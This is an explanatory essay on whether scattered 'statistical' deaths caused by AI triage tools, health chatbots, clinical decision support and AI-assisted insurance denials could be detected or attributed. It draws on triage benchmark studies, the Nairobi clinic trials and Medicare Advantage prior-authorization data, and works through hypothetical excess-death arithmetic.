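# Would diffuse statistical deaths from AI-mediated decisions ever be noticed?

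## What is a statistical death, and how could an AI decision cause one?

A statistical death is a death that people can detect only as part of an increase in total deaths, because nobody can tell which person would otherwise have lived. If a city's air gets dirtier and forty more residents than usual die that year, no doctor can tell those forty from the thousands who would have died anyway. An identified death is the death of a known person, traceable to a particular event or decision, such as a car crash or a wrong injection. The distinction has become newly important because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now influence who gets emergency care, which treatments insurers pay for and who can borrow money, and millions of people ask chatbots about their health. A small change in risk, repeated over that many decisions, could cause or prevent many deaths without anyone being able to identify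 a single person who was killed or saved.

In *The life you save may be your own*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1968) predicted that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas, strangers would swamp the post office with coins for her. But he thought few people would shed a tear or get out a checkbook over a report that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and cause "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths".

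Schelling's essay on public spending introduced the term "value of statistical life" and shifted attention from individual lives to risk, according to *Retrospectives*, Banzhaf's (2014) history of the idea. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, without knowing whose it would be. Banzhaf thinks Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problems of putting a price on life, but that the shift to risk only made them more complicated.

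### Why identified victims get more attention

In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in the United States, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) used her case to ask why people respond differently to identified victims. It considered four possible explanations: people know vivid details about her, her death is certain if nobody acts, the harm has already begun, and she is the entire group at risk. In the first study, 86 people rated accident scenarios one at a time and another 41 compared them side by side.

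Vivid details about the victim made no difference. People gave no more priority to rescuing a young secretary on her way to see her parents than to rescuing an anonymous crash victim. Certainty had some effect on people who rated scenarios separately, but people who compared them side by side showed no significant preference for preventing ten certain deaths over ten expected ones. Timing had a slight effect in the opposite direction from the one expected, with more of the separate raters favoring a rescue before the harm than after it. The share of the at-risk group that could be saved mattered most. Half of the respondents thought it more important to save all 25 people who die each year at one highway interchange than to save 25 of the 50,000 who die on all American roads, and only a small minority thought the reverse. For every other explanation, the most common answer was that both cases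 mattered equally.

Deaths fall on a scale from statistical, where a whole population faces a tiny risk, to identified, where every member of a small group faces certain death. A faulty AI tool that one hospital uses on a few hundred patients is closer to the identified end than a faulty chatbot with users in every town, even if both cause the same number of deaths.

Spreading a risk does not always make it feel smaller, though. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) applies probability weighting, the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are, to a pollution example. It shows that, under some assumptions, harm seems smallest when the risk is spread widely enough that nobody can name the victims but narrowly enough that most people carry no risk. That result concerns people who know how the risk is spread, so it does not apply to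 a patient who has never heard of the software that ranked her.

Later experiments moved the question to charity, where the evidence has since weakened. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people gave more when the recipient had already been chosen than when the choice was still to come, even though they learned nothing personal about the recipient. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) found that donors favored an identifiable victim over statistical ones. But FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, part of a public atlas of replication attempts, lists one repeat of the 2007 experiment, in which Maier and colleagues found an effect size of zero to three decimal places. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review led by Rene Bekkers of VU Amsterdam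 in which the effect also failed to appear in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

It would be a mistake to rely much on the claim that people are callous about statistics, and the problem of unseen deaths doesn't depend on it. When an identified person dies, the family asks questions, and sometimes a coroner, lawyer or reporter does too. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents for fatal and near-fatal cases and found well over 30 fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles, along with chatbot conversations that preceded suicides and a handful of cases involving services such as a ranking system for liver transplants. In each case, somebody had connected a particular harm, or the danger of one, to a particular system. A statistical death has no identifiable victim, so even a compassionate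 public has nobody to respond to.

### Risk, excess and slow harm

In epidemiology, baseline risk is a person's chance of dying in a given period without the influence under study. About 3 million of the roughly 340 million people in the United States die each year, so the average baseline risk is about 0.9% a year. The risk is far lower for a student and far higher for a nursing-home resident. Exposure is contact with the influence, here an AI system's advice or an institution's AI-assisted decision. Relative risk is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, so a relative risk of 1.05 means a 5% higher chance of dying.

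The number of deaths a relative risk adds depends on the baseline risk of death. At a baseline of 0.9%, a relative risk of 1.05 adds 45 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Among frail patients with a baseline of 10%, the same relative risk adds 500.

Those added deaths are excess deaths, or deaths above the number the baseline risk predicts. Since everyone dies eventually, an excess death in a given year is one that came too soon, but the count does not show whether it came a few weeks or forty years early. Deaths can also fall below the expected number, in which case something has saved lives.

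Harm can also be acute or chronic. Acute harm follows its cause quickly and visibly, as one event, like a robot striking a worker. Chronic harm builds up slowly or is spread thinly across many people and decisions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method of collecting incidents favors acute harm, because harms such as growing dependency or subtle persuasion "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". Chronic harm can still include sudden deaths. A man who stays home with chest pain on a chatbot's advice may die within the hour, but if the same advice slightly raises the risk for a million other people, the harm as a whole is chronic, and his death looks like any other heart attack to an outside observer.

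### From an AI output to a death

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI now shapes which health decisions people make, how they make them and what care they receive, and that epidemiologists should study it as they study air pollution or tobacco. An AI system can cause a death in four steps. The system produces an output, such as a score, a ranking or a paragraph of advice. A person or an automatic rule decides differently because of it. The new decision changes someone's care or finances. That change raises or lowers the person's risk of dying.

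For example, a woman comes to an emergency department with vague chest discomfort, and software scores her as low priority. The nurse, who would otherwise have ordered a heart tracing at once, accepts the score, and a heart attack goes untreated for three hours. This is under-triage, judging a case less urgent than it is, and it raises her chance of dying. She may well survive. If she doesn't, the death certificate will correctly list a heart attack. Financial decisions can raise the risk of death less directly. If a lender's model turns down a loan, the household may let its health insurance lapse, and an illness may go untreated until late.

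A bad score from an AI system causes no death if the nurse overrules it, if the nurse would have made the same decision without it, or if the wait turns out to be harmless. The right comparison is with what would have happened without the system. Nurses also under-triage patients on their own, and a tool that makes fewer of these mistakes than they do saves lives even if it still makes some.

Parikh and colleagues cite work in which AI improved the prioritization of emergency patients, and other work in which algorithms trained on past health spending underestimated how ill Black patients were. They also stress that people can be exposed without using AI themselves, through the software their insurer or hospital uses. A single model update can change the exposure of millions of people at once. A flaw in a widely used system recurs wherever the system runs, so it can affect far more patients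 than one doctor's bad habit.

The size of the effect follows from one multiplication:

**excess deaths = people exposed × share whose decision changed × change in their risk**

As a purely hypothetical example, suppose 10 million Americans use an AI health assistant, and in one year 1% of them (100,000 people) act differently because of it, for example by stopping a blood thinner or putting off going to hospital. If this raises the yearly risk of death by 0.5 percentage points for each of them, the result is 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 500 excess deaths a year, or about 0.02% of all US deaths.

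Nobody has measured these figures for any real product, but the first is plausible. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which one in six American adults, or more than 40 million people, used chatbots for health information at least monthly. The third is large for a person of average baseline risk. An increase of 0.5 points takes that person from 0.9% to 1.4%, a relative risk above 1.5. For a frail patient who starts at 10%, the relative risk is a modest 1.05, as in the earlier example. Averaged over all 10 million users, the added risk is 1 in 20,000.

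The result is negative if the last factor is negative. If the assistant instead persuaded the same 100,000 people to take their pills or see a doctor sooner, and this lowered their yearly risk of death by 0.5 percentage points, the formula would give minus 500. That means 500 people would be alive at the end of the year who would otherwise have died, and nobody could name them either.

Real tools would probably prevent some deaths and cause others, and a single total would hide how many they caused. Suppose the assistant lowers the risk of death by 0.5 percentage points for 60,000 of the 100,000 people and raises it by the same amount for the other 40,000. It prevents 300 deaths and causes 200, so it saves 100 lives on net. That is good overall but terrible for the 200, who may well be a distinct group, such as patients on an unusual drug. A net figure of zero could also hide hundreds of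 deaths.

The formula needs to be applied more carefully where people compete for the same resource. When software moves one emergency patient up the queue, somebody else moves down, so it also changes the care of some patients it scored exactly as a nurse would have.

### Three ways to notice a death

Noticing the 500 deaths in the example could mean three things. Analysts might detect them by finding more deaths in the data than expected from the baseline. They might attribute them by showing that the AI assistant, rather than some other change that year, caused the excess. Or they might only calculate them by multiplying the exposure by a risk already known from other research, without observing a rise in deaths.

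Detecting excess deaths and identifying their cause are separate tasks. A health agency could detect excess deaths caused by AI decisions and blame influenza. A researcher could calculate from usage records and drug trials that AI decisions caused 500 deaths, while the national death count showed nothing unusual.

Radiation safety has a similar official scheme. *Attribution of Radiation Health Effects and Inference of Radiation Risks*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 2023, takes it from a United Nations scientific committee. After a high dose, doctors can attribute one person's illness to radiation. After a moderate dose they can't, but researchers can attribute an increase in illness across a population. At low and very low doses neither is possible, and experts can only infer a risk. The scheme treats detection and attribution together, perhaps because people who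 study a radiation leak already suspect radiation. With AI the two need separating, because excess deaths could appear in the figures before anyone suspected software.

The IAEA bases its safety standards on inferred risks and allows regulators to use such risks to protect people. But it says regulators should not use those standards to attribute illnesses to radiation, particularly after low doses. By that rule, the 500 deaths would be a fair reason to change the assistant but a poor basis for claiming it had killed 500 people. The rule is sensible, though it can make an undetectable harm sound like one that did not occur.

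Calculation also requires data, and AI companies hold most of it. As Parikh and colleagues point out, most of what researchers know about AI use comes from platform data such as chat logs. These data cover only active users. Logs can show how many people asked about a blood thinner, but they rarely show who then stopped taking it.

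## What do triage and medication tools do to the risk of death?

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the figure as more than 230 million. Many of these people want help with a lab result or an upcoming appointment, and a wrong answer is unlikely to kill them. But in an OpenAI survey of 1,042 American adults who had used AI for health care in the previous three months, 55% had used it to check or explore symptoms, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day*. If one in 10,000 of the weekly users had a real emergency, 30,000 people a week would be consulting ChatGPT when they should be going to a hospital.

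What happens to those people is hard to find out. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes stages of increasingly strong evidence, starting with tests on past cases, moving to silent deployment, in which a tool runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output, and ending with randomized comparison against routine care. Most tests of consumer chatbots are still at the first stage.

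### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature of its chatbot. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested it within days, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the design. The team wrote 60 patient scenarios across 21 specialties. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to assign each scenario one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. The team ran each scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no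 insurance.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. Medical Economics reported that it also over-triaged nearly 65% of the non-urgent cases, recommending a doctor's visit when home care would have been enough. It did best on cases of intermediate urgency.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the model keeps changing, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. The first point has some force, because OpenAI says that among people with access to the dedicated health feature, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. Mount Sinai says ChatGPT Health has about 40 million daily users, but in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) that figure covers everyone who asks ChatGPT a health question. So most of the people exposed weren't using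 the product the study tested.

A bigger problem is that the 52% rests on very few cases. Only four of the 60 scenarios had "emergency department now" as the single right answer, and they covered just two conditions, each written once with test results and once without. The conditions were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had 16 versions, which gave 64 responses in total. Of these, 33 recommended too little urgency, and 28 of the 33 were for asthma. The *Peer Review File* (2026) that accompanies the paper gives this breakdown. After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

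The two sets together have 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% measures how often the tool misses real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. A referee objected that people in true emergencies are more likely to call an ambulance than to open an app. That is probably right for a collapse or a stroke, but less obviously so for an asthma attack that has slowly worsened since the morning, which is the sort of case the tool got wrong.

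The wrong answers also looked competent. The asthma answer mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of poor breathing, and then added that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The ketoacidosis answer named the condition correctly but recommended outpatient care, although ketoacidosis always needs emergency treatment. A patient, or a relative reading the chat afterward, would have seen a calm, well-informed paragraph.

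In borderline cases, adding a misleading remark, such as a bystander's reassurance, raised the chance of a change in the recommended urgency from 3.3% to 13.3%, and 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care. Friends and relatives often reassure each other, so a weakness like this would affect many conversations without being noticeable in any one of them. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their estimate of the odds of under-triage for Black patients ranged from about half to more than seven times the odds for others, which they acknowledge does not exclude a clinically meaningful difference.

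### Newer models and other tests

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used the same 60 scenarios, without the 16 variations, and changed only the format.

The original prompt required a single letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. With it, the models under-triaged in 8 of 48 responses to emergencies (17%), all in the asthma case without test results. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might tell them and let the models answer in ordinary prose, under-triage rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's wording but again required a letter, the rate was 21%. ChatGPT Health itself missed one of the four emergencies when tested on their basic versions.

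All of the "misses" behind the 50% figure were recommendations to get care the same day. The graders counted these as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no same-day option. 60% of the prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report. In an earlier experiment by the same group, Gemini 3.1 Pro got an asthma case right in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in 25 of 25 when it could write freely. The two Claude models got it right every time in both formats.

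So the same model can look lethal or faultless on the same patient. That weakens the headline figure a good deal, but it doesn't show that the tools are safe. Whether "see a doctor today" is dangerous for someone whose asthma is getting worse depends on how long the visit takes to arrange and how quickly the lungs fail. No written case includes that information.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies 23 times and rated their confidence as high every time. They also rated it as high for 95.6% of all answers, so the rating was nearly useless as a warning. Ramaswamy's team had found a similar problem with ChatGPT Health, whose confidence did not predict accuracy when they compared answers to the same scenario.

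Some developers would rather limit what these systems decide. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) evaluated 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category instead of writing advice. The best triaged 72.1% of synthetic cases correctly and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1% of 10,000 real cases. The models were better at identifying emergencies early. At a 5% error margin, the best model could settle whether a case was an emergency for about half of users, and the rest would need a longer assessment. Someone has to choose that margin in advance, and for a tool with millions of users, that choice partly determines how many people it will wrongly send home.

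### Harm by omission

People ask about more than triage, and the NOHARM benchmark covers medication, tests, counseling and follow-up. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built it from real electronic consultations, in which a general physician writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. It has 100 core cases in ten specialties and 1,000 variants of them. For each core case, eight language models proposed possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Physicians checked the merged list, and three of them then rated each action from 1 (should clearly not happen) to 9 (clearly should). Recommending an action rated 1 or failing to recommend one rated 9 counts as a severe error only if all three raters agreed on the severity.

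In the latest version, which includes models from spring 2026, individual systems gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Clinical tools that look up medical literature before answering did better than general chatbots. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

That last result affects whether anyone would notice. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose, the dose is in writing, and a pharmacist or coroner can find it. If it leaves out a blood test that would have caught a failing kidney, the record contains an otherwise good plan and a later death from kidney failure, but no incorrect instruction.

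Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, which carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system they tested did better, so withholding a flawed tool can also kill people. But this baseline makes the systems look better than they should, because the real alternative to an AI consultation is usually a general physician with reference books. The cases are also complicated outpatient problems of fairly low urgency, and "potential for severe harm" is a panel's opinion about a written plan, so an error rated severe might kill one patient in three or one in three thousand.

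### What happens when people use the tools

*Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, by Ranji, summarizes a randomized study that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers gave adults descriptions of common medical situations and asked them whether and how to seek care. Some could use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and the others used whatever they would normally turn to. The models gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on their own, but accuracy fell dramatically when members of the public supplied the information. People with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

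Part of the trouble came from participants, who left out details or misread the replies. The models also focused too much on a single term or gave inconsistent answers to similar symptoms.

This explains why a model's score on written cases predicted users' decisions so poorly. In a written case, a physician has already picked out the facts that matter and put them in order. Fraile Navarro and colleagues criticize the Mount Sinai scenarios for this, because the patients in them describe exact durations and count their inhaler doses. A real patient with ketoacidosis may not know that her thirst is relevant and may ask about a stomach bug instead. The model may answer that question correctly and still miss the ketoacidosis. A benchmark measures only the step from a good description to a good answer, and a mistake before or after that step can still lead to a bad decision.

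Some evidence is more encouraging. Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, describes a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do after using an AI symptom checker and what care they then got. The tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. The result may differ from Bean's partly because a symptom checker normally asks its own questions, so the user needn't know which details matter. This is a guess, since the two studies also differ in nearly everything else.

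Doctors also don't get the full benefit of AI tools. NOHARM includes a randomized study of 101 American physicians, who wrote management plans for some cases with conventional resources only and for others with GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked. Their plans were better with AI, but they exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it, often left out good recommendations it had made, and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a similar but starker result from an earlier trial, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

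### The Nairobi clinics

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship, see most of the patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the visit until the officer has looked at it.

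*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits at 15 clinics where some officers had the tool and others didn't. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians who read the notes with patients' identities removed found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. The researchers calculate that it prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

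In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the tool, yet about 96% of patients recovered or improved. Most errors in primary care do no lasting damage, because most people who visit a clinic have something that gets better anyway. A tool can therefore remove thousands of errors and change very few outcomes, and it could presumably add thousands with equally little effect.

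Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. Two patients did die during the study, according to iAfrica, and reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if staff had followed the alerts. Reviewers could link these identified deaths to the tool because its alerts were on file. Deaths caused by a missing alert would have been much harder to identify.

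Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

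On those raw figures the tool looks very slightly harmful, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer it looks helpful. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two results differ because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic contributed 24 control patients and 329 AI patients, while another contributed 585 and 90. If some clinics see sicker people, the raw comparison is misleading. The adjusted result is the better guide, though its confidence interval still includes no effect and a small harm. Even in a randomized trial of more than 9,000 people with careful follow-up, a reasonable statistical choice changed the sign of the result.

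Deaths were far too rare to compare. Across both groups, six patients died and 27 were hospitalized. One or both of these events happened to 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group, and the interval around that comparison runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Reviewers examined each event and found no causal link to the tool, which is reassuring about obvious failures. But case-by-case review is poor at detecting harm from a slightly worse plan for an already sick patient, because each death will have a good medical explanation.

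In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the outputs as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision about the advice was justified in only 28.4%. Notes, recorded diagnoses and treatment plans were better in the AI group, but antibiotic use, malaria prescribing and treatment for high blood pressure did not differ between the groups.

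Njeri, a clinician who uses the tool, does not share these doubts. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, she recalls a child whose condition she would ordinarily have missed. The tool prompted her to look again, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. She may well be right about that child. Stories like hers persuade people that a tool works, but they are compatible with an average benefit of any size, including none.

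### Hospital tools

Hospitals are a better place to look for an effect on deaths because their patients have a much higher baseline risk. In the best-known result, published in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2024, unexpected deaths at a Toronto hospital fell by 26% after it introduced software that estimates which inpatients are about to deteriorate and alerts staff. On a ward where two patients in 100 die unexpectedly, a fall of that size would mean about five fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions.

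This early result compares patients admitted before the change with patients admitted after it, so any other improvement over the same period, such as better staffing, would make the software look more effective. Still, a reduction this large is believable for a tool of this type, because the patients are already in the hospital, the alert goes to a nurse or doctor who can act within minutes, and the software doesn't depend on what a frightened person chooses to type.

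The same kind of software can fail without ward staff noticing. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model that was already in use in hospitals when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not exposed the problem because staff saw a mix of right and wrong alerts, as they would with any warning system, and the patients it missed looked like patients whose sepsis had come on fast.

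Two big screening trials did not measure cancer deaths either, as Sánchez points out. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened, without an increase in the cancers that surfaced between screenings. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Both results probably mean lives saved, since the purpose of screening is to find cancers and precancerous growths early, but some of the extra breast cancers may never have threatened anyone. Sánchez also reports a study in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterward. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so AI may not have caused the drop. If it did, this is a chronic harm that is especially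 hard to notice, because it appears only when the AI is switched off.

### From an error rate to a death rate

Multiplying the 52% from the ChatGPT Health study by the number of users would not give a death toll, because deaths also depend on how often people follow the advice, what they would have done without it, and how often the resulting delay is fatal.

As an invented example, suppose a million people with real emergencies consult a chatbot in a year. Without it, 60% would have gone to hospital at once and 40% would have waited. Half of the million follow its advice, and the rest do what they would have done anyway. Waiting adds one percentage point to the risk of death.

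If the chatbot under-triages 17% of these people, it wrongly reassures 170,000. Of those, 60% would have gone to hospital and half of that group follow its advice, so it delays care for 51,000 people, and 510 die as a result. It also tells the other 830,000 to go to hospital. Of those, 40% would have waited and half of that group follow its advice, so 166,000 get there sooner, and 1,660 live who would have died. On balance, the chatbot saves 1,150 lives.

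At an under-triage rate of 52%, the same arithmetic gives 1,560 deaths and 960 lives saved, a net loss of 600 lives. The two rates come from the Mount Sinai data, with and without the textbook emergencies, so the choice of test cases is enough to change the estimate from a net gain in lives to a net loss.

In this simple model, the break-even point is an under-triage rate of 40%, the same as the share of people who would have waited without the chatbot. This follows from assuming that users are as likely to follow advice to wait as advice to seek care, and that the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to their own. A chatbot's error rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the human one. Human error leaves plenty of room for improvement. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States.

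However, patients' and chatbots' mistakes are probably related. A vague, slowly worsening illness is easy for a patient to dismiss, and the Mount Sinai evidence suggests that chatbots also tend to under-rate it. When both make the same mistake, the chatbot's advice makes no difference, because the patient would have stayed home anyway. The harm comes when people who were rightly worried stay home because the chatbot reassured them, and no benchmark counts these cases.

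The example also leaves out over-triage. If a chatbot sends large numbers of healthy people to a crowded emergency department, other patients wait longer, and a count of deaths among chatbot users would miss any deaths among those patients.

Two of the missing numbers would be fairly cheap to collect. A company could ask a random sample of users what they had been planning to do before the conversation and, a few days later, what they did. Cotte and colleagues collected something close to this for a symptom checker. The risk from delay has to be worked out from medical records separately for each condition, because a few hours can be decisive for a stroke while a week makes no difference for most sore throats.

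## Can insurance and credit decisions change who dies?

A patient can ignore a chatbot, and the Nairobi clinicians often ignored theirs, but an insurer's refusal to pay is harder to get around. The patient can appeal, pay out of pocket or go without, depending partly on money and stamina. Credit decisions affect health less directly.

### How insurers use AI

Insurers can check a treatment beforehand, by requiring their approval before they will pay (prior authorization), or afterward, when they decide whether to pay the bill (claims review). At either stage, a program typically compares the doctor's paperwork with the insurer's coverage criteria, approves clear matches at once and passes the rest to a nurse or doctor. In a survey that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners published in 2025, 84% of 93 American health insurers said they used AI or machine learning in some part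 of their business.

AI-assisted insurance review can help patients. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) accept in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that faster reviews could mean faster treatment, but also describe a rise in reports of blanket denials. Bair (2026) notes in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that prior authorization can curb unsafe treatment as well as delay good treatment, and prefers the term "AI-assisted" because clinicians review cases too.

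How much a clinician's review adds to the software's decision varies. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software matched diagnoses against a list of accepted tests, which is much simpler than machine learning. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. That is a fair point, but patients may still have received the bill.

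### Fifty-three million requests

The best public numbers on insurance denials come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that more than half of Americans on Medicare choose over the traditional government-run program. Insurers ruled on 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

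That works out to roughly 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. The share of unappealed denials that were wrong is probably well below 80.7%, because people probably appeal the cases they expect to win, and some reversals happen only because the doctor has now sent a missing document. The data don't allow a much narrower estimate.

Comparing insurers by their denial rates is also misleading. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, which makes UnitedHealth look three times as strict. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance 3.0, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 members. A health agency that used denial rates to look for dangerous insurers could easily pick the wrong ones.

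KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers denied 12% of standard Medicare Advantage requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The rise from 7.7% to 12% is not evidence that denials increased by half, because the newer figure was calculated differently. It covers only the largest insurers and is weighted by enrollment, which gives a lot of weight to UnitedHealth, an insurer that denies a high share of relatively few requests.

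The 2025 figures include a new statistic, the denial rate for expedited requests, which was 10%. Requests are expedited when the normal wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. If AI denials cause deaths, many would probably be among these patients. Insurers did not have to report how many such requests they received, which treatments they refused or whether software played a part. KFF thinks technology such as AI probably helps explain why the median decision took about a day, and quick approvals help urgent patients.

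### Care after the hospital

Overall denial rates mix knee braces with chemotherapy. In 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services looked more closely at post-acute care, the treatment people receive after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that won approval |
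|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average. Long-term care hospitals take people with several serious conditions, and rehabilitation facilities take people recovering from strokes and brain injuries. These patients are much frailer than the average Medicare member, so the same relative increase in risk would cause far more deaths among them.

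According to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an American Medical Association article, the inspector general warned that extra days in a hospital raise the risk of infections and falls, and linked longer waits for rehabilitation after a brain injury to poorer recovery. Insurers also denied skilled nursing care to nursing-home residents at nearly four times the rate for other members. In the association's own survey, 26% of doctors said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. The association lobbies against prior authorization, and the survey is weak evidence because the doctors were judging a process they dislike.

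The 95% reversal rate for skilled nursing denials surely partly reflects patients who needed the care. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials they think were right, because a denial they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating.

*Long-Term Care Hospitals: A Case Study in Waste*, by Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, examines what happened when these hospitals opened in new areas. Most of their patients would otherwise have gone to less expensive skilled nursing facilities, and they did no better in the long-term care hospitals and worse on some measures. If that result still holds, an insurer could deny 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals without causing any deaths, provided the patients promptly got a bed in a skilled nursing facility instead. Denials of skilled nursing care are more worrying because the alternative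 is often going home.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known accusation against an algorithm in this kind of care concerns nH Predict, developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care by comparing them with records of millions of earlier patients. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. A Senate investigation later found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, though it did not establish how much of the rise came from the software.

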